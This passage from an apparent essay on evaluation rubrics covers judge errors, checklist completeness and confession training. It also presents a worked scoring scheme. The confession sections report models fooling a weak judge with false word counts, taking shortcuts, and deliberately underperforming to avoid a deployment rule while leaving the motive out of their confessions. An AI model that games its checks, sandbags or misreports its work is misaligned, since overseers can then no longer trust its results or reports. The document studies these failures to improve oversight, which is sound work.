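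Small error rates add up on long lists. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of present items as absent, makes these errors independently, and flags an output if any item is marked absent. It would then flag about 10% of complete outputs with a ten-item list and 32% with a 38-item list. This is another reason to let only the critical items trigger a flag.

### Who knows what belongs on the list?

A list helps only if someone already knows what should be on it, and that person might notice a gap without it. This is less of a problem when a source sets the limits of what belongs on the list. Fox and colleagues' extraction found 13 facts worth recording that the people who wrote the consultations had forgotten to put on their own lists, though they knew the cases as well as anyone could. A fuller list helped the students who rated cars for much the same reason.

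The objection is much stronger when there is no source. Chen and colleagues found that models could turn a given rule into a working program almost perfectly, but did badly when they had to work out the requirements themselves. When models wrote tests for programming tasks, only 19% to 42% of correct programs passed, because the models had invented requirements that weren't in the task. Mistakes in answer keys also carry over into training. A model rewarded for matching a model-written vocabulary key was 18.5 points less accurate, measured against WordNet, than one trained on the full key. The loss was 1.9 points when the rule was simple and the key was nearly complete.

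An evaluator can test a list on known examples without knowing everything that belongs on it. Chen and colleagues discarded any set of tests that rejected a program known to be correct. This reduced the share of correct programs rejected from 58–92% to 5% or less, but left only 5–39% of the test sets.

That check finds lists that demand too much, but finding lists that demand too little requires an output that satisfies every item and is still inadequate. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a way to do this called completeness probing. A model writes an answer that satisfies the rubric, a reviewer names what the answer still lacks, and another model turns the valid complaints into new criteria. Some complaints matter only to someone who follows that answer's approach, and according to the procedure's instructions, these shouldn't become requirements for everyone.

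The reviewer still has to notice what is missing, but criticising a concrete answer is easier than writing a rubric from scratch. How well probing works depends on what the reviewer knows. If no one in the process has heard of the third reading trial, it won't get onto the list. Such gaps matter even more in training. *RubricArmor* (2026) treats a missing essential criterion as an opening for reward hacking, because any error the criterion would have caught goes unchecked.

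### Rewarding authors for admitting gaps

The author often knows what it left out, so an evaluator could give it a reason to say so. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to do this with language models. After answering, the model receives a request for a separate report, which OpenAI calls a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions and goals its answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

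A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. So a model that took a shortcut keeps any reward it got for the answer and gets more for admitting the shortcut. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had the opposite effect, because mentioning a hack lowered the score.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. Because this is a share of all cases, it does not by itself show how often the model confesses when it breaks its instructions. If the model had broken them in 20% of cases, for instance, it would have failed to admit it in 22% of those cases.

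A second experiment used a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The task was to write sentences of exact lengths, and the model learned to fool the judge by putting a false word count after each sentence. The same judge scored the confessions, so the model could have learned to fool it there too, but the confessions became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

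*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that cheats on a task might still confess, by comparing how hard it is to earn reward honestly and by cheating. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the judge, so cheating earns more on the task. In the confession, the model can show how it cheated. If the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, and another trick would still work only half the time, honesty earns more.

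This argument works best for misconduct that leaves evidence. A judge can easily check a confession such as "I wrote (12) after a sentence that doesn't have 12 words", but a report that nothing important is missing is as hard to check as the original answer. Confessions failed mostly when the model was confused or hadn't detected its own mistake, and a model that never found the third trial can't confess to leaving it out. This kind of reward is therefore better suited to information the model found and left out than to information it never found.

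A model's confession can also leave things out. Barak and colleagues found that training seemed to make confessions worse on tests of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted that it had given wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high scorers. They also warn that a model may answer questions honestly but omit what nobody thought to ask about. Because the confession begins with a list of goals, it again raises the question of what belongs on the list.

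OpenAI calls the work a small-scale proof of concept and notes that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) adds that training one model both to answer and to confess could, in theory, make its answers worse. The paper's method puts the honest reporting in an add-on that stays inactive while the model writes its answer.

Leaving disclosure out of the reward has unpredictable results. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a small model that had already learned to admit failure and trained it on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. Across 20 training runs, the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Even tiny differences in how the computer rounded numbers could change the outcome.

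The average rate of admission hardly fell, from 68% to 63%, and it rose in half of the runs. So rewarding only results left it largely to chance whether this model admitted its failures, rather than steadily teaching it to hide them. A developer who measured only accuracy wouldn't have known which kind of model the training had produced. In a related test, the rate of a polite phrase also varied widely across runs until the researchers tied the phrase to an explicit rule, which nearly every run then followed. If disclosure behaves the same way, evaluators who want it should ask for it explicitly and score it.

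### A worked scoring scheme

In the invented example of the reading research summary, the evaluator lists the facts in the three trial reports before reading any summary. The evaluator marks a fact as required if a head teacher might act differently without it, optional if it is useful for other reasons, and irrelevant otherwise.

| Item | Grade | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils in two trials gained 8 points, or four months if the summary explains the conversion | required | 3 |
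| A third, larger trial found no gain | required | 3 |
| Every trial lasted one term, so nobody knows whether the gain persists | required | 3 |
| The pupils' ages | optional | 0.5 |
| The name of the reading test | optional | 0.5 |
| The names of the schools | irrelevant | 0 |
| The design of the workbooks | irrelevant | 0 |

The evaluator marks each item separately and gives half marks for a required item that is only partly covered. The pass mark is 7. A summary that leaves out a required item without a note saying so can score at most 5. With a note stating what isn't covered, it can score at most 6. A separate check covers false statements.

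Three example summaries contain nothing false. The concise one gives only the three required items, in two sentences. The selective one reports four months of progress in two trials without explaining the conversion, and adds the pupils' ages, the test, the schools and the workbooks. The third includes every required and optional item except the trial that found no gain.

| Summary | Required marks | Optional marks | Final score | Share of all seven facts covered |
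|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 9 | 0 | 9 | 43% |
| Selective | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 64% |
| All but the third trial | 6 | 1 | 5 (7 before the limit) | 57% |

A simple count of facts, with half credit for the unexplained conversion, would rank the concise summary last and the selective one first. The scheme reverses this order because it gives no marks for padding and deducts at most one for brevity. It also removes the main reason to hide bad news. Under the averaging rule, a weak result lowers the score of a strong report, but this scheme gives three marks for reporting the third trial, whatever it found.

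Without the limit, the third summary would have reached the pass mark despite missing its most important fact. Adding "this summary doesn't cover trials that found no gain" would raise its score from 5 to 6, which is still a fail. The admission earns a mark because the head teacher then knows what to look for.

Another evaluator could reasonably set different marks and limits. The judge could also check wrongly. If it accepted absent items as often as the judge in Zhu's test, about one time in ten it would credit the third summary with the missing trial and give it full marks.

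The scheme fails if the evaluator has only the two favourable trial reports, because the third trial never gets onto the list. A partial remedy is to require the author to say how they searched for trials and how many they found. The evaluator can put this requirement on the list without knowing what the search would find.
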